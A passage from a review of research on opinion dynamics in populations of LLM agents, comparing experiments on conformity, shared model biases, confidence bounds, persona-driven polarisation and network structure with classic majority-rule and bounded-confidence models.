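The researchers also gradually changed the number of inflexible agents, from many on one side to many on the other, and then reversed the process. The population switched sides at a different point in each direction. Physicists call this hysteresis, and it is the reason a magnet stays magnetised after the external field is gone. The agents had no memory, but the group's earlier state persisted in the list of current verdicts, which each agent read and helped to reproduce. The switching points that the formula predicted from β and h closely matched the observed ones.

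Galam's inflexible agents can also leave a lasting change. If enough of them bring a population in groups of three to consensus on A and then become ordinary members, every group still has a majority for A, so nothing changes back. Without a bias, any majority survives after those who created it leave. In the LLM experiments, however, the new majority lasts only if it can withstand the agents' own preference.

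### The same forces in debates

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, independently arrived at almost the same equation, again with terms for conformity and bias. The agents first answer alone, then revise over several rounds after seeing the others' answers. Okawa could also set the bias directly by making the LLM more likely to produce one of the two answers. With GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.1 405B, a weak bias grew into near-consensus at low sampling temperatures, but higher temperatures prevented this.

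De Marzo and colleagues found almost no effect of temperature, but they only compared values from 0.1 to 0.5, while Okawa tested values up to 1.5. In two more realistic tasks, choosing investments and judging the quality of AI-written answers, Okawa found that debates at temperatures below about 0.5 quickly settled on a biased answer and performed worse.

The estimated strength of conformity varied widely across eleven LLMs. It was highest for DeepSeek V3 and positive for the Llama models. For the GPT-4.1 models it was negative on a task with gender stereotypes, meaning that agents were slightly less likely to choose what the others had chosen. This is hard to reconcile with the near-consensus that GPT-4.1 Nano agents reached on the same task, because in the theory such a consensus results from conformity. The agents may instead have agreed because they shared a preference.

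Mixing LLMs within a group weakened the effect. Groups of three identical agents running GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek V3 ended between m = −0.7 and +0.5, depending on the bias that Okawa had set. Mixed groups stayed between −0.5 and +0.2, close to what the equation predicted from the single-LLM groups. But mixing cannot cancel out a preference that the LLMs share, and De Marzo and colleagues found that most of their nine LLMs lean the same way on most topics.

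### Which preference is it?

A single number h combines several reasons for preferring an answer. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, separated these reasons in dialogues between two agents on twelve topics, ranging from climate change and abortion to whether pizza is better than sushi. Each agent started with an assigned opinion between −2 (strongly disagree) and +2 (strongly agree), then exchanged arguments with the other for five rounds. After every round, the researchers asked each agent for its opinion but did not leave the question in its memory.

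They modelled each change of opinion as the sum of four pulls:

- interaction, towards the other agent's opinion;
- topic bias, towards the LLM's own position on the question;
- agreement bias, towards "agree", whatever the statement;
- anchoring bias, which draws the second agent towards the opinion the first one started with.

To tell topic bias from agreement bias, they asked about each statement and its negation. An agent with a position on whether humans have free will should give opposite answers to the two versions, while an agent that merely likes to agree says yes to both. All four pulls fade during the conversation. These are their estimated strengths at the first exchange, in the model's own units, so that only the relative sizes are meaningful:

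| LLM | Interaction | Topic | Agreement | Anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.037 | 0.063 | −0.015 | −0.035 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.019 | −0.015 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.023 | 0.029 | 0.022 | −0.036 |
| DolphinMixtral 8x7B | 0.014 | 0.036 | 0.010 | −0.002 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.000 | −0.013 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.004 | 0.002 | −0.001 | −0.007 |

Topic bias is stronger than interaction in the four open models, and in all six LLMs it explains more of the opinion changes than any other pull does on its own. Most pairs of agents moved towards a position typical of the topic, usually within one round. On climate change, that position was between 1.3 and 2.0 for every LLM except Grok, whose estimate was too uncertain to use. Anchoring explains very little on its own, even though its figures look large.

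Interaction outweighs topic bias in GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, but this doesn't show that these LLMs are easily influenced. Their agents changed their opinions the least, and Brockers and colleagues point out that interaction dominates partly because the biases are so small. For Grok, the margin of error on the interaction strength extends to about zero, and its agents' opinions barely moved closer together during the conversation.

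Agreement bias can hide an LLM's position. When asked outside a conversation, Llama 3.1 8B mostly agreed that humans possess free will, scoring 0.86, but it did not reject the opposite statement either. The model fitted to its dialogues puts its position at −1.99, close to total disagreement, probably because the fit attributes the agreement to agreement bias. An experimenter who offers "agree" and "disagree" as options A and B would measure agreement bias together with any bias towards A or B, and might mistake the combined effect for a view on free will.

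Topic bias appears to come from training. Brockers and colleagues fine-tuned five copies of Mixtral on Telegram messages about climate change, each copy on messages expressing a different degree of agreement. The position the agents drifted towards shifted accordingly, and it became negative for the copy trained on strong disagreement, which prompting had not achieved in the unmodified LLMs.

### When agents earn points for matching

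In a naming game, two agents picked at random each choose a word without seeing the other's choice. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its latest encounters and tries to maximise its own score. The agents don't know they belong to a population and aren't rewarded for agreement across it, but repeated pairings can still lead them all to the same word.

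Unlike De Marzo and colleagues' agents, agents in a naming game earn points for matching each other. The game is a coordination task, like choosing which side of the road to drive on, and giving up a favourite word in such a task is different from giving up a view on immigration.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied this game with two words, a reward of 100 points and a penalty of 50. An agent that remembers at most five encounters can have 1,365 different memories. The researchers recorded how likely the LLM was to choose each word with each memory, then used these probabilities to simulate populations. In checks, the simulations closely matched populations of real LLM agents. They used GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B with eleven pairs of words.

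In populations of 24 agents, interaction sometimes strengthened the agents' initial preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created a preference where there had been none. Agents on all four LLMs started with nearly the same leaning between "her" and "his", but the Phi-4 and QwQ-32B populations converged on "her" and the other two on "his".

Group size affected which word the agents settled on. For GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended with "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% as the group grew. Llama 3.1 70B agents preferred "straight" to "gay" when they had no memories, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

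Part of the explanation is that luck matters more in small groups, an effect that can be calculated from De Marzo and colleagues' curve. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, the disfavoured option wins only if m falls below −0.43. If every agent picks its starting option by coin toss, a group of six starts below that threshold 11% of the time, and a group of 50 about 0.1% of the time.

The reversals arise because the agents' leanings change with experience. Luck cannot explain them, and neither can a fixed h, which from an even start always favours the same option. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* traced this change in agents that had no initial preference between the letters M and Q. They almost always repeated their letter after a match and switched after a failure. The symmetry was gone by the third encounter, when an agent that had failed first with M and then with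 Q chose M 85% of the time, but one that had failed in the reverse order chose Q only 45% of the time. In such a population, testing agents before they interact does not reveal which option will win.

### Adding a bias to the two opinion models

Neither the basic bounded-confidence model nor the basic majority-rule model includes a bias towards a particular opinion. In Hegselmann and Krause's model, agents only average the opinions within their confidence bound, so no opinion can leave the population's starting range. Two agents on their own who both strongly deny that climate change matters would deny it forever. Brockers and colleagues' LLM agents drift towards agreeing that it matters. To reproduce this drift, the averaging rule needs a pull towards a fixed position that acts on agents even when they already agree with everyone within their confidence bound.

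When Hegselmann and Krause's rule amounts to a strict majority vote between two options, a bias h towards A moves the agents' switching point from m = 0 to m = −h. At h = 0.2, for example, A wins if its initial share is above 40%, and B wins if A's share is below that.

The nearest equivalent to h in Galam's model is k, the chance that an evenly divided group chooses A. An LLM agent with β = 2 and h = 0.2 chooses A 69% of the time when it sees an even split. With k = 0.69 and groups of four, A needs 37% of the population to win. Under the LLM curve it needs about 29%, because h affects every decision, while k matters only when a group ties.

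A strong preference can overturn a larger majority among LLM agents than in Galam's model with groups of four. In those groups, A needs 23% initial support even when every tie goes its way, so a population that starts with 5% for A always ends at B. LLM agents with β = 2 and h = 0.3 go from the same start to near-consensus on A. In Galam's model, this happens only when the groups are pairs, which have no such threshold.

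## Do LLM agents ignore opinions far from their own?

In most experiments, LLM agents do not ignore opinions far from their own. An agent that reads such an opinion usually moves towards it, or drifts towards the LLM's own preference whatever it reads. The Hegselmann-Krause model produces polarisation because its agents ignore opinions more than ε away from their own, and researchers have found little sign of such a cutoff in LLM agents. Lasting camps do form in some populations, mostly when the prompt tells agents to favour their own side or gives them firm characters, or when agents choose whom to hear.

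### Moving towards, ignoring, moving away

Suppose two equal camps hold opinions of 0.2 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. In every round each agent may move towards the other camp by a tenth of the gap, ignore it, or move away from it by a tenth of the gap:

| Round | Towards | Ignoring | Away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.20 and 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.26 and 0.74 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.14 and 0.86 |
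| 2 | 0.31 and 0.69 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.07 and 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0 and 1 |
| 10 | 0.47 and 0.53 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0 and 1 |

If agents move toward distant opinions, the camps merge; if they ignore those opinions, the camps persist; and if they move away from them, the camps end up at opposite ends of the scale. Verdicts alone wouldn't show these differences, so nearly all the relevant experiments use ratings or score the agents' texts.

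Evidence for a confidence bound has to show that the same agent responds to opinions near its own and ignores distant ones. Stable opinion camps are not enough, because a stubborn agent, which ignores all other opinions, would also stay in its camp.

### Fitting opinion models to LLM discussions

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Ju, Williams and colleagues (2024) found that single updates by Llama 2 and Llama 3 agents could come close to the Hegselmann–Krause model's averages. This is the result most favourable to that model, but their program applied the confidence bound by removing every post further than ε from the agent's opinion before the LLM saw the prompt. The agents therefore had no distant opinions to ignore. The fit shows that an LLM can average the opinions it reads, and even this depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

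In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) let agents read posts far from their own opinions. Their populations of 30 agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-VL 8B or Gemma 3 4B and argued about climate change, vaccines or gun control. Before posting, each agent read up to ten random posts from its neighbours and a reminder of its initial stance. A separate program scored each post by comparing it with a text in favour and a text against. For every combination of LLM and topic, the researchers fitted eight opinion models to 24 runs and tested their predictions on another eight runs.

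The models combine averaging over neighbours with up to three further ingredients. Stubbornness pulls an agent back to its own starting opinion. Bias pulls all agents towards one shared opinion. Distance-weighting gives each neighbour a weight in the average proportional to

exp(−γ × distance)

where γ sets how quickly the weight falls. This fades smoothly, without the sharp cutoff at ε. For Gemma 3 on climate change, the best fit was γ = 1.41. On the scale used, which runs from −1 to +1, a neighbour 0.2 away then has a relative weight of 0.75, one at a distance of 1 has 0.24, and one at the opposite end still has 0.06.

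Weighting neighbours by how close their opinions were changed the prediction error by a few percent at most, and not measurably once the model included bias. For Llama 3.1 on climate change and gun control, the best γ was 0, which means near and far neighbours counted equally. Adding stubbornness also barely reduced the error, even though the prompts kept reminding agents of their stance. Adding bias cut the error in the predicted average opinion by 81% to 88% for Llama 3.1 and by 56% to 66% for Qwen3. Gemma 3's reductions fell in between, except on climate change, where its error rose slightly.

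This is weaker evidence against a confidence bound than it appears. Neighbours supplied between 0.4% and 17% of the weight in each update, so it made little difference which neighbours an agent preferred. The formula also rescales the weights to add up to one, so an agent whose neighbours all hold distant opinions follows them as strongly as if their opinions were close, while a Hegselmann-Krause agent would ignore them. Probine and colleagues describe the strength of distance-weighting as weakly identified in their set-up.

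A true cutoff was among the candidates that Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, fitted in November 2026. Ten agents, with starting opinions evenly spaced from −0.8 to +0.8, discussed subsidies for electric vehicles for 20 rounds. Everyone read everyone's statements, and a six-question survey measured each agent's opinion after every round. The bounded-confidence model won for none of the six LLMs:

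| LLM | Best-fitting model | Final spread (start: 0.47) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | averaging with stubbornness | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | averaging with stubbornness | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | averaging with stubbornness | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | drift towards one shared opinion | 0.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | pull towards the ends of the scale | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | no clear winner | 0.08 |

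The spread, measured as the standard deviation of the agents' opinions, fell for all six LLMs, including Claude Sonnet 5, whose best-fitting model contains an outward pull. On a second topic, the four-day working week, averaging with stubbornness fit best for five of the six. The best model for an LLM could change with the topic, and its lead was sometimes narrow, notably for GPT-4.1 on electric vehicles. Bounded confidence did not fit best for any LLM on either topic, though no other model fit best in every case.

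However, *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in populations mixing several LLMs, agents had more influence on others with similar opinions, and agents with extreme opinions interacted selectively. If agents running on the same LLM also tend to hold similar opinions, some of this apparent influence could come from a preference they share.

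### How a shared preference can look like a confidence bound

Suppose an LLM prefers 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each agent moves a fifth of the way there in every round, paying no attention to anyone else. An observer who sees single updates could draw quite different conclusions:

| Agent's opinion | Neighbour's opinion | Agent's next opinion | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.54 | following a near opinion |
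| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.70 | ignoring a distant opinion |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.38 | moving away |

The top two rows fit the Hegselmann-Krause rule with any ε from 0.1 to just under 0.5. The rule would predict 0.55 and 0.70, and a difference of 0.01 would be too small to detect given the noise in an LLM's answers. Brockers and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own dialogues, where agents further from the LLM's preferred position moved more. They note that different mechanisms can produce similar trajectories, and they leave a bounded-confidence threshold for later work. Their equation assumes that the pull between two agents keeps growing with the distance between them.

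An experimenter can separate the explanations by starting the agent at the same opinion each time and varying its neighbour's. Under a pure preference, an agent at 0.5 moves to 0.54 whether its neighbour is at 0.6, at 0.1 or absent. Under the Hegselmann-Krause rule with ε = 0.3, it moves to 0.55 when the neighbour is at 0.6 and stays at 0.5 when the neighbour is at 0.1 or absent.

In June 2026, Yang varied the opinion of a group of five neighbours in this way. For Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a straight line explained at least 92% of the variation in the agents' answers. With a confidence bound, the answers would stop varying once the neighbours' opinion was more than ε from the agent's own. For an agent in the middle of the scale, with neighbours' opinions spread evenly across it, a bound of 0.3 would reduce the share that a straight line explains to (0.3/0.5)³, or about 22%. These two LLMs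 evidently treated distant numbers much like near ones.

A second test is whether a population's opinions stay within their starting range. They always do under the Hegselmann-Krause rule, but a shared preference can carry opinions outside that range. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that opinions leave the range in some LLM families and stay inside it in others. Averaging alone can't explain opinions that leave the range. Agents whose opinions stay inside it don't necessarily have a confidence bound, because the same happens when agents are stubborn or average everyone's opinion.

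### Direction and compromise in debates

If a confidence bound is the same in both directions, agents at 0.3 and 0.7 either influence each other or ignore each other. In *Selective agreement, not sycophancy*, Cau and Pansanella (2025) found instead that agents in multi-round debates were more likely to accept a position that agreed more with the statement under discussion. The agent at 0.3 would therefore tend to move up while the one at 0.7 stayed. Populations consistently converged, and they conclude that agents showed "neither bounded confidence nor indiscriminate agreement". Fallacious arguments also changed opinions, especially irrelevant ones and appeals to credibility.

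The one-sidedness may come from agreement bias. Brockers and colleagues report that agents in the Ship of Theseus debates run by Cau's group tended to agree with the statement even when the experimenters negated it. Rewording the statement could therefore reverse an agent's answer without changing the distance between the two views.

A distance-based rule also fails when agents with distant opinions move towards the middle. Cisneros-Velarde (2025), in *Biases in Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models*, had 18 agents decide how much funding to give an unnamed item. Half initially favoured full funding and half favoured none, and random pairs then exchanged opinions 90 times. If ε were smaller than the distance between full and no funding, no agent would ever change its opinion. Averaged over 20 runs with Llama 3 70B, 82% of agents finally favoured partial funding,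 16% none and 3% full. Many explained their answer as a compromise.

When the agents remembered their past opinions, only 62% ended at partial funding and 28% at none. Memory made them more consistent, and the outcome varied much more from run to run. With the smaller Mistral 7B, 97% of memoryless agents went from the same start to no funding, mostly because they declined to name an amount. When the item was "destructive bombs" instead of "Thing A", 62% of the memoryless Llama 3 agents finished at none. So the same two camps, equally far apart, could reach a compromise or a near-consensus at one end, depending on the LLM and the item.

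### Telling agents to favour their own side

The view that LLM agents agree unless a prompt prevents it goes back to a 2023 experiment by Chuang and colleagues, in which agents with assigned characters discussed claims in pairs. According to Brockers and colleagues, the agents converged on the scientific view. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* reports that they fragmented only when the prompt told them to show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. Yang re-examined this finding with LLMs of 2026 and found that the agents reached agreement on debatable claims by averaging one another's opinions, and on settled facts because some LLMs imposed their own answer.

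Yang also tested whether agents move away from opponents. An agent with a strong opinion faced a hostile neighbour, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.7-Max. Agents on all five LLMs moved towards the neighbour or stayed where they were. This matters for forecasts because, of the three responses, only moving away can widen a small difference between two camps.

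The same five LLMs then ran populations with two communities, one starting low on the scale and one high. Yang measured the gap between the communities' opinions at the end as a share of the gap at the start:

| Prompt | Final gap ÷ initial gap |
|---|---|
| Default | 0.38 to 0.55 |
| With confirmation bias | 1.02 to 1.09 |

By default, communities that started 60 points apart on the 0–100 scale would have finished 23 to 33 points apart. With the confirmation-bias prompt, they did not converge in any LLM and moved slightly further apart. This is close to what bounded confidence predicts for two distant camps, so the Hegselmann-Krause model may suit agents with such a prompt. The result shows that these LLMs can play a person who discounts opposing views, but because the prompt caused this selectivity, it gives no reason to expect the same behaviour unprompted.

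Yang concludes that polarisation is always induced, but in another experiment in the same paper, some groups stayed divided without a confirmation-bias prompt. In this experiment, groups of six agents debated in free text. Groups running Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 nearly agreed, with average final spreads of 3.0 and 4.6 points, while those running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.7-Max remained 59 to 76 points apart. Agents that barely respond to arguments will preserve whatever division they start with, so repulsion is not needed to explain these gaps.

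Distance doesn't seem to explain it either. DeepSeek's agents responded most strongly of all five when a single neighbour stated a number, but hardly moved when a group argued in prose. The format of the message changed their behaviour, whereas a confidence bound depends only on the distance between opinions.

### Assigned characters

Many simulations give each agent a persona, a short description of the character it should play. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues tested whether strong personas are enough to keep the opinions of two groups apart. Five agents played characters firmly in favour of electric-vehicle subsidies, such as a climate scientist who considers them a moral necessity, and five played characters firmly against, such as the head of a taxpayers' union. The researchers did not tell the agents to discount the other side. As a control, other agents with the same personas answered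 the survey for 20 rounds without discussion.

| LLM | Final spread, with discussion | Final spread, survey only | Agents still on their starting side after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.71 | 0.67 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 97% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.39 | 0.58 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 60% |

Every agent kept to its assigned side when there was no discussion. When the agents did discuss, those using two LLMs stayed in clearly separate camps, while those using Claude Opus 5 largely abandoned theirs. Personas can therefore produce lasting polarisation without any instruction about opposing views, but only with some LLMs.

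The GPT-4.1 agents in favour of subsidies even became more extreme, moving on average from +0.67 to +0.91. The spread of opinions grew even more in the control, so this shift is not evidence of repulsion. Repeatedly answering the survey in character seems to make these agents more extreme, and hearing opponents seems to limit the effect a little.

The same check weakens another apparent case of polarisation. Using the earlier, less committed personas, Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues gave agents group labels that matched their opinions and made agents more influential within their own group. The spread among GPT-4.1 agents rose from 0.47 to 0.58, which the researchers describe as outright polarisation. But agents with the same personas and no discussion reached 0.60, so group identity may mainly have shielded the agents from their opponents' moderating influence. Agents running on the other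 five LLMs did not diverge under this condition.

### Agents that choose whom to hear

Even if an agent responds to every opinion it reads, it can still choose not to read some. In a further experiment by Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues, each agent chose which peers to take seriously based only on their statements, and then read statements only from those peers. On a scale from −1 to +1, the peers that GPT-4.1 agents dropped were on average 0.49 further from the agents' own opinions than the peers they kept. The difference was 0.33 for Claude Sonnet 5, 0.17 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and about zero for the other three models.

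For GPT-4.1 this preserved two camps, with a final spread of 0.44, compared with 0.34 when every agent heard all the others. This is the closest evidence to an unprompted confidence bound, though an average difference can't show whether there is a sharp cutoff. The selectivity also depended on agents already being divided. When all agents started neutral, they stayed close together, and GPT-4.1 agents no longer favoured peers with similar opinions. None of the LLMs tested polarised when agents could keep only their single most convincing peer.

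The main counter-example is a much larger study, *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents* (Piao, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran populations of 1,000 agents, mainly on ChatGPT, and got comparable results with other LLMs, including Llama 3. Each agent wrote down reasons for its opinion, chose to contact either an existing connection or a random stranger, and wrote a message to persuade that agent. After reading the messages from its connections, it updated its opinion. The researchers assigned no personas and describe the interaction as free of preset rules.

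At the start, 40% of agents were neutral on a five-point political scale and the rest leaned left or right. As agents moved into left-leaning and right-leaning camps, the neutral share fell to 22.5% on party allegiance, 5.1% on an abortion ban and 0.4% on gun control. Interactions within the same camp increased and eventually made up between 48.5% and 88.3% of the total.

In the original runs, the left-leaning camp was larger because right-leaning agents sometimes changed sides even after talking to someone who shared their opinion. To correct this, Piao and colleagues had agents check their output against their current opinion and rewrite the output until it matched, which balanced the camps. This check makes it harder for an agent to change its mind, so the balanced runs are weaker evidence of spontaneous polarisation, but the original runs also split without it.

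These populations polarised without a confirmation-bias prompt, so Yang's claim that polarisation is always induced is too broad. The results don't support the Hegselmann-Krause explanation either. When most agents start at or near the middle, that rule draws the others inwards, since most of the opinions within reach lie in that direction, but in these populations the middle emptied. Piao and colleagues attribute the split to agents hearing mostly from their own side and collecting more and more reasons for it. In this respect the process is closer to Martins's rule, under which agreement makes agents more certain, than to averaging.

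It is less clear why this happened here and not in the smaller experiments. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues started their agents at exactly neutral in the runs that did not split, whereas most of Piao and colleagues' agents already leaned one way. The instruction to persuade and the LLMs used, most of which are older, may also matter. In populations of ten, agents also have few others in their camp to get new arguments from.

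Choosing like-minded contacts does not always have such a strong effect. In *Agent-based Modeling* (2026), Jiang, Teng and colleagues reconnected every agent in each round to the five peers whose stated opinions were closest to its original one. The starting opinions came from Reddit comments on gun control and abortion. Clusters of like-minded agents formed in every population, whether it contained LLM agents, agents that followed a numerical rule, or both. But the populations of LLM agents were less polarised than the rule-based ones, largely because LLM agents gave up their original positions and moved towards the peers assigned to them.

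Once camps have formed, it matters whether agents have little contact with different opinions or discount the ones they encounter. Piao and colleagues tried to reduce the division in populations that had already split. Encouraging individual agents to seek out and consider other opinions worked better than changing the network directly, which had only a limited effect.

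## How does a fixed network change the outcome?

A fixed network can preserve a split that would disappear if agents met at random. It also affects how quickly a population agrees and how many inflexible agents it takes to overturn that agreement. It less often changes which option wins, because the LLM's own preference usually matters more.

### A majority vote among permanent neighbours

In Galam's model, individuals join a new random group in every round, so no local majority lasts. On a fixed network, an agent hears the same neighbours every time. Suppose six agents form a ring with the verdicts A, A, A, B, B, B, and each takes a majority vote of itself and its two neighbours. Nobody ever switches, so the population stays polarised. If three of the six met at random instead, the group would contain both verdicts nine times out of ten, and the agent in the minority would then switch.

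Two neighbours on a ring who agree will never change their verdicts, because each already has two of the three votes that decide its verdict. A ring with two adjacent As and two adjacent Bs can therefore never reach consensus. If 50 agents choose their first verdicts by coin toss, only about one start in 20,000 lacks either kind of pair.

The split is less durable if a whole group changes together. In Krapivsky and Redner's version for a line, three adjacent agents meet and all adopt the majority opinion. On the ring of six, a meeting of agents 3, 4 and 5 would turn agent 3 to B and move the border by one place. Borders move randomly in this way until two meet and disappear, which explains why consensus on a ring takes time proportional to N². This randomness also means that the initial minority can win even in a very large population, though Krapivsky and Redner found this only in one dimension.

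Chen and Redner, in *Majority Rule Dynamics in Finite Dimensions*, found that about a third of evenly split populations on a square grid form stripes, which are broad bands of opposite opinion. Their rough explanation is that if each quarter of the grid reaches its own consensus, four of the 16 possible combinations form two stripes. In one run on a 50 by 50 grid, a clear stripe had formed after 100 steps, but consensus took 1,850. Even a small initial lead makes stripes rare. They formed in only 5% of runs at m = 0.08.

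When whole groups update together, the stripes of opposing verdicts always disappear eventually. If each agent changes only its own verdict, the stripes can last forever, because an agent beside a straight border shares its verdict with three of its four neighbours. This second rule is closer to the experiments on LLM agents. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025), which compares agents on Gemini 1.5 Flash with a majority-vote model, also notes that populations on regular grids can stop changing before they agree.

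If all agents update at once under majority rule, the population may never stop changing. On a finite network whose links run both ways, however, it always ends in a fixed state or a cycle of two steps, like the alternating ring of ten. Goles and Olivos, and independently Poljak and Sura, proved this theorem, which *(Biased) Majority Rule Cellular Automata* (2017) relies on. The population gets there within as many rounds as the network has links, which is 250 for 50 agents with ten neighbours each. Agents in a cycle may switch in every round, as disordered agents often do, but an experimenter can recognise the cycle because every verdict matches the one two rounds earlier.

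The final state can be hard to calculate even when we know how the process must end. *The Two-Dimensional Majority Rule is P-Complete* (2026) shows that exact prediction on a grid belongs to a class of problems that probably can't be solved much faster than by working through the rounds one by one.

### How random answers release a frozen split

An LLM agent sometimes switches even when most of its neighbours agree with it. For a neutral agent with β = 2 that sees only its neighbours' verdicts, the adoption curve gives these chances:

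| Position | Neighbours on its own side | Chance of switching |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a camp | all | 1.8% |
| Beside a straight border on a grid | 3 of 4 | 12% |
| At a border on a ring | 1 of 2 | 50% |

On the ring of six, the four border agents choose by coin toss, so the borders shift at random and the split soon ends. A straight stripe on a grid lasts longer, but each agent along its border still switches in about one of every eight updates.

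In Li and Zehmakan's networked version of Galam's model, breaking ties by coin toss is enough to guarantee consensus on any connected network. As long as both verdicts remain, at least one agent holding A has a neighbour holding B. These two may meet as a pair, and a coin toss then decides which verdict both adopt. Once all agents in this model agree, they never change their verdict, whereas LLM agents can still dissent from a unanimous group.

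Randomness therefore also hinders agreement, because new dissenters keep appearing inside each camp. On a large square grid, neutral agents who update one at a time need a β of about 1.76 to sustain a majority, instead of just over 1. This value follows from Lars Onsager's 1944 solution for a magnet on such a grid. Agents with β = 1.5 would hold a large majority if everyone saw everyone, but would remain disordered on the grid. On a large ring, no value of β is high enough to sustain a majority.

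If the agents prefer one option, the borders tend to move in its favour. With β = 2 and a bias of h = 0.2 towards A, a B agent beside a straight border switches 23% of the time, while an A agent on the other side switches only 6% of the time. A large enough patch of As will therefore tend to spread across the grid. In a large, fully connected population with the same β and h, As that start at 5% would remain a small minority for a very long time. Metastable majorities may therefore break down much sooner when agents hear only their neighbours.

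### Two out of ten and twenty out of a hundred

These calculations assume that an agent responds to the share of its neighbours on each side, however many neighbours it has. Baumann and Starnini tested this assumption in November 2026 with agents running on Mistral 7B, a small open LLM. They prompted each agent to act as a social media user trying to maximise engagement. They showed it a post, stated how many of the accounts it followed supported the post, and asked it whether to reshare the post. Two of the four posts were about migration, one was about defunding the police and one was about gun rights.

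An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post did the same with a probability of at most 0.01. When it saw 20 of 100, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. The agents did not simply respond to the number of sharers either. The point at which sharing became more likely than not changed with degree:

| Accounts followed | Share of them needed | Number of them needed |
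|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | 6–7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | 9–15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | 12–18 |

The adoption curve's bias h towards sharing rises from about 0.4 for an agent with 20 contacts to about 0.8 for one with 152. The table mainly shows a change in where an agent's response begins. Baumann and Starnini consider the rise in h consistent with β declining in larger groups, but β measures how steeply an agent responds.

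An average over agents with different numbers of contacts (degrees) can therefore be badly misleading. In the most uneven network, only 11% of the 1,000 agents had ten or more contacts. The calculation gave each degree equal weight, however few agents had it, so these agents' degrees accounted for 94% of the average response and the typical agent appeared much too willing to share. The averaged rule predicted that a post would spread through the whole network from almost no initial sharers. In the runs with LLM agents, between 6% and 15% of agents had to share it initially, depending on the post.

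On a sparse network, the averaged rule could instead underestimate sharing. An agent with three contacts, one of whom had shared the gun-rights post, shared it 82% of the time, while the averaged rule gave 45%. With an average of two contacts per agent, this post could spread from under 2% of agents to 73%, which the averaged rule failed to predict. The error disappears when all agents have the same number of contacts. When the response was measured separately for each number of contacts, the predictions closely followed the LLM populations, apart from a slightly earlier spread for two posts.

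Agents cannot unshare a post, so accepting is final, but an agent that declines is asked again whenever more of its contacts share. If it had a 20% chance of accepting each time, it would have a 67% chance of sharing by the fifth request. An agent that gave a fresh verdict each time would still choose A only 20% of the time. The comparison between 2 of 10 and 20 of 100 is relevant to repeated verdicts, but the final number of sharers does not predict collective opinion. It also comes from one LLM and one prompt, and a prompt that asks for a considered judgement might produce a different pattern.

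### Speed, and agreement that needs lasting neighbours

More links usually bring faster agreement, and in one experiment an old formula predicted the speed well. For *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, published in January 2026, 20 agents on Gemini 2.0 Flash discussed topics such as bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. The researchers compared them with DeGroot averaging, in which the weights that agents give one another form a matrix. The size of its second-largest eigenvalue, λ₂, is the factor by which disagreement eventually shrinks in each round. The time it takes to halve is therefore

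ln 2 / (−ln λ₂)

In a ring of 20 agents who give equal weight to themselves and each of their two neighbours, λ₂ is about 0.97 and disagreement takes about 21 rounds to halve. If everyone gives everyone equal weight, λ₂ is 0 and the agents agree after one round. The halving times in the LLM discussions closely matched the formula. However, the prompts had told agents how much weight to give their own opinion and their neighbours'. When the prompts left out the self-weights, the final spread of opinions was 0.165 instead of 0.083 on a scale from 0 to 1. The match therefore partly reflects how well the LLM followed instructions.

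The agents in a naming game receive no such weights, and on a network they meet only their neighbours, one at a time. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents using the choice probabilities that Flint and colleagues had recorded for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B. The agents don't know how many neighbours they have, so any effect of the network comes from who meets whom.

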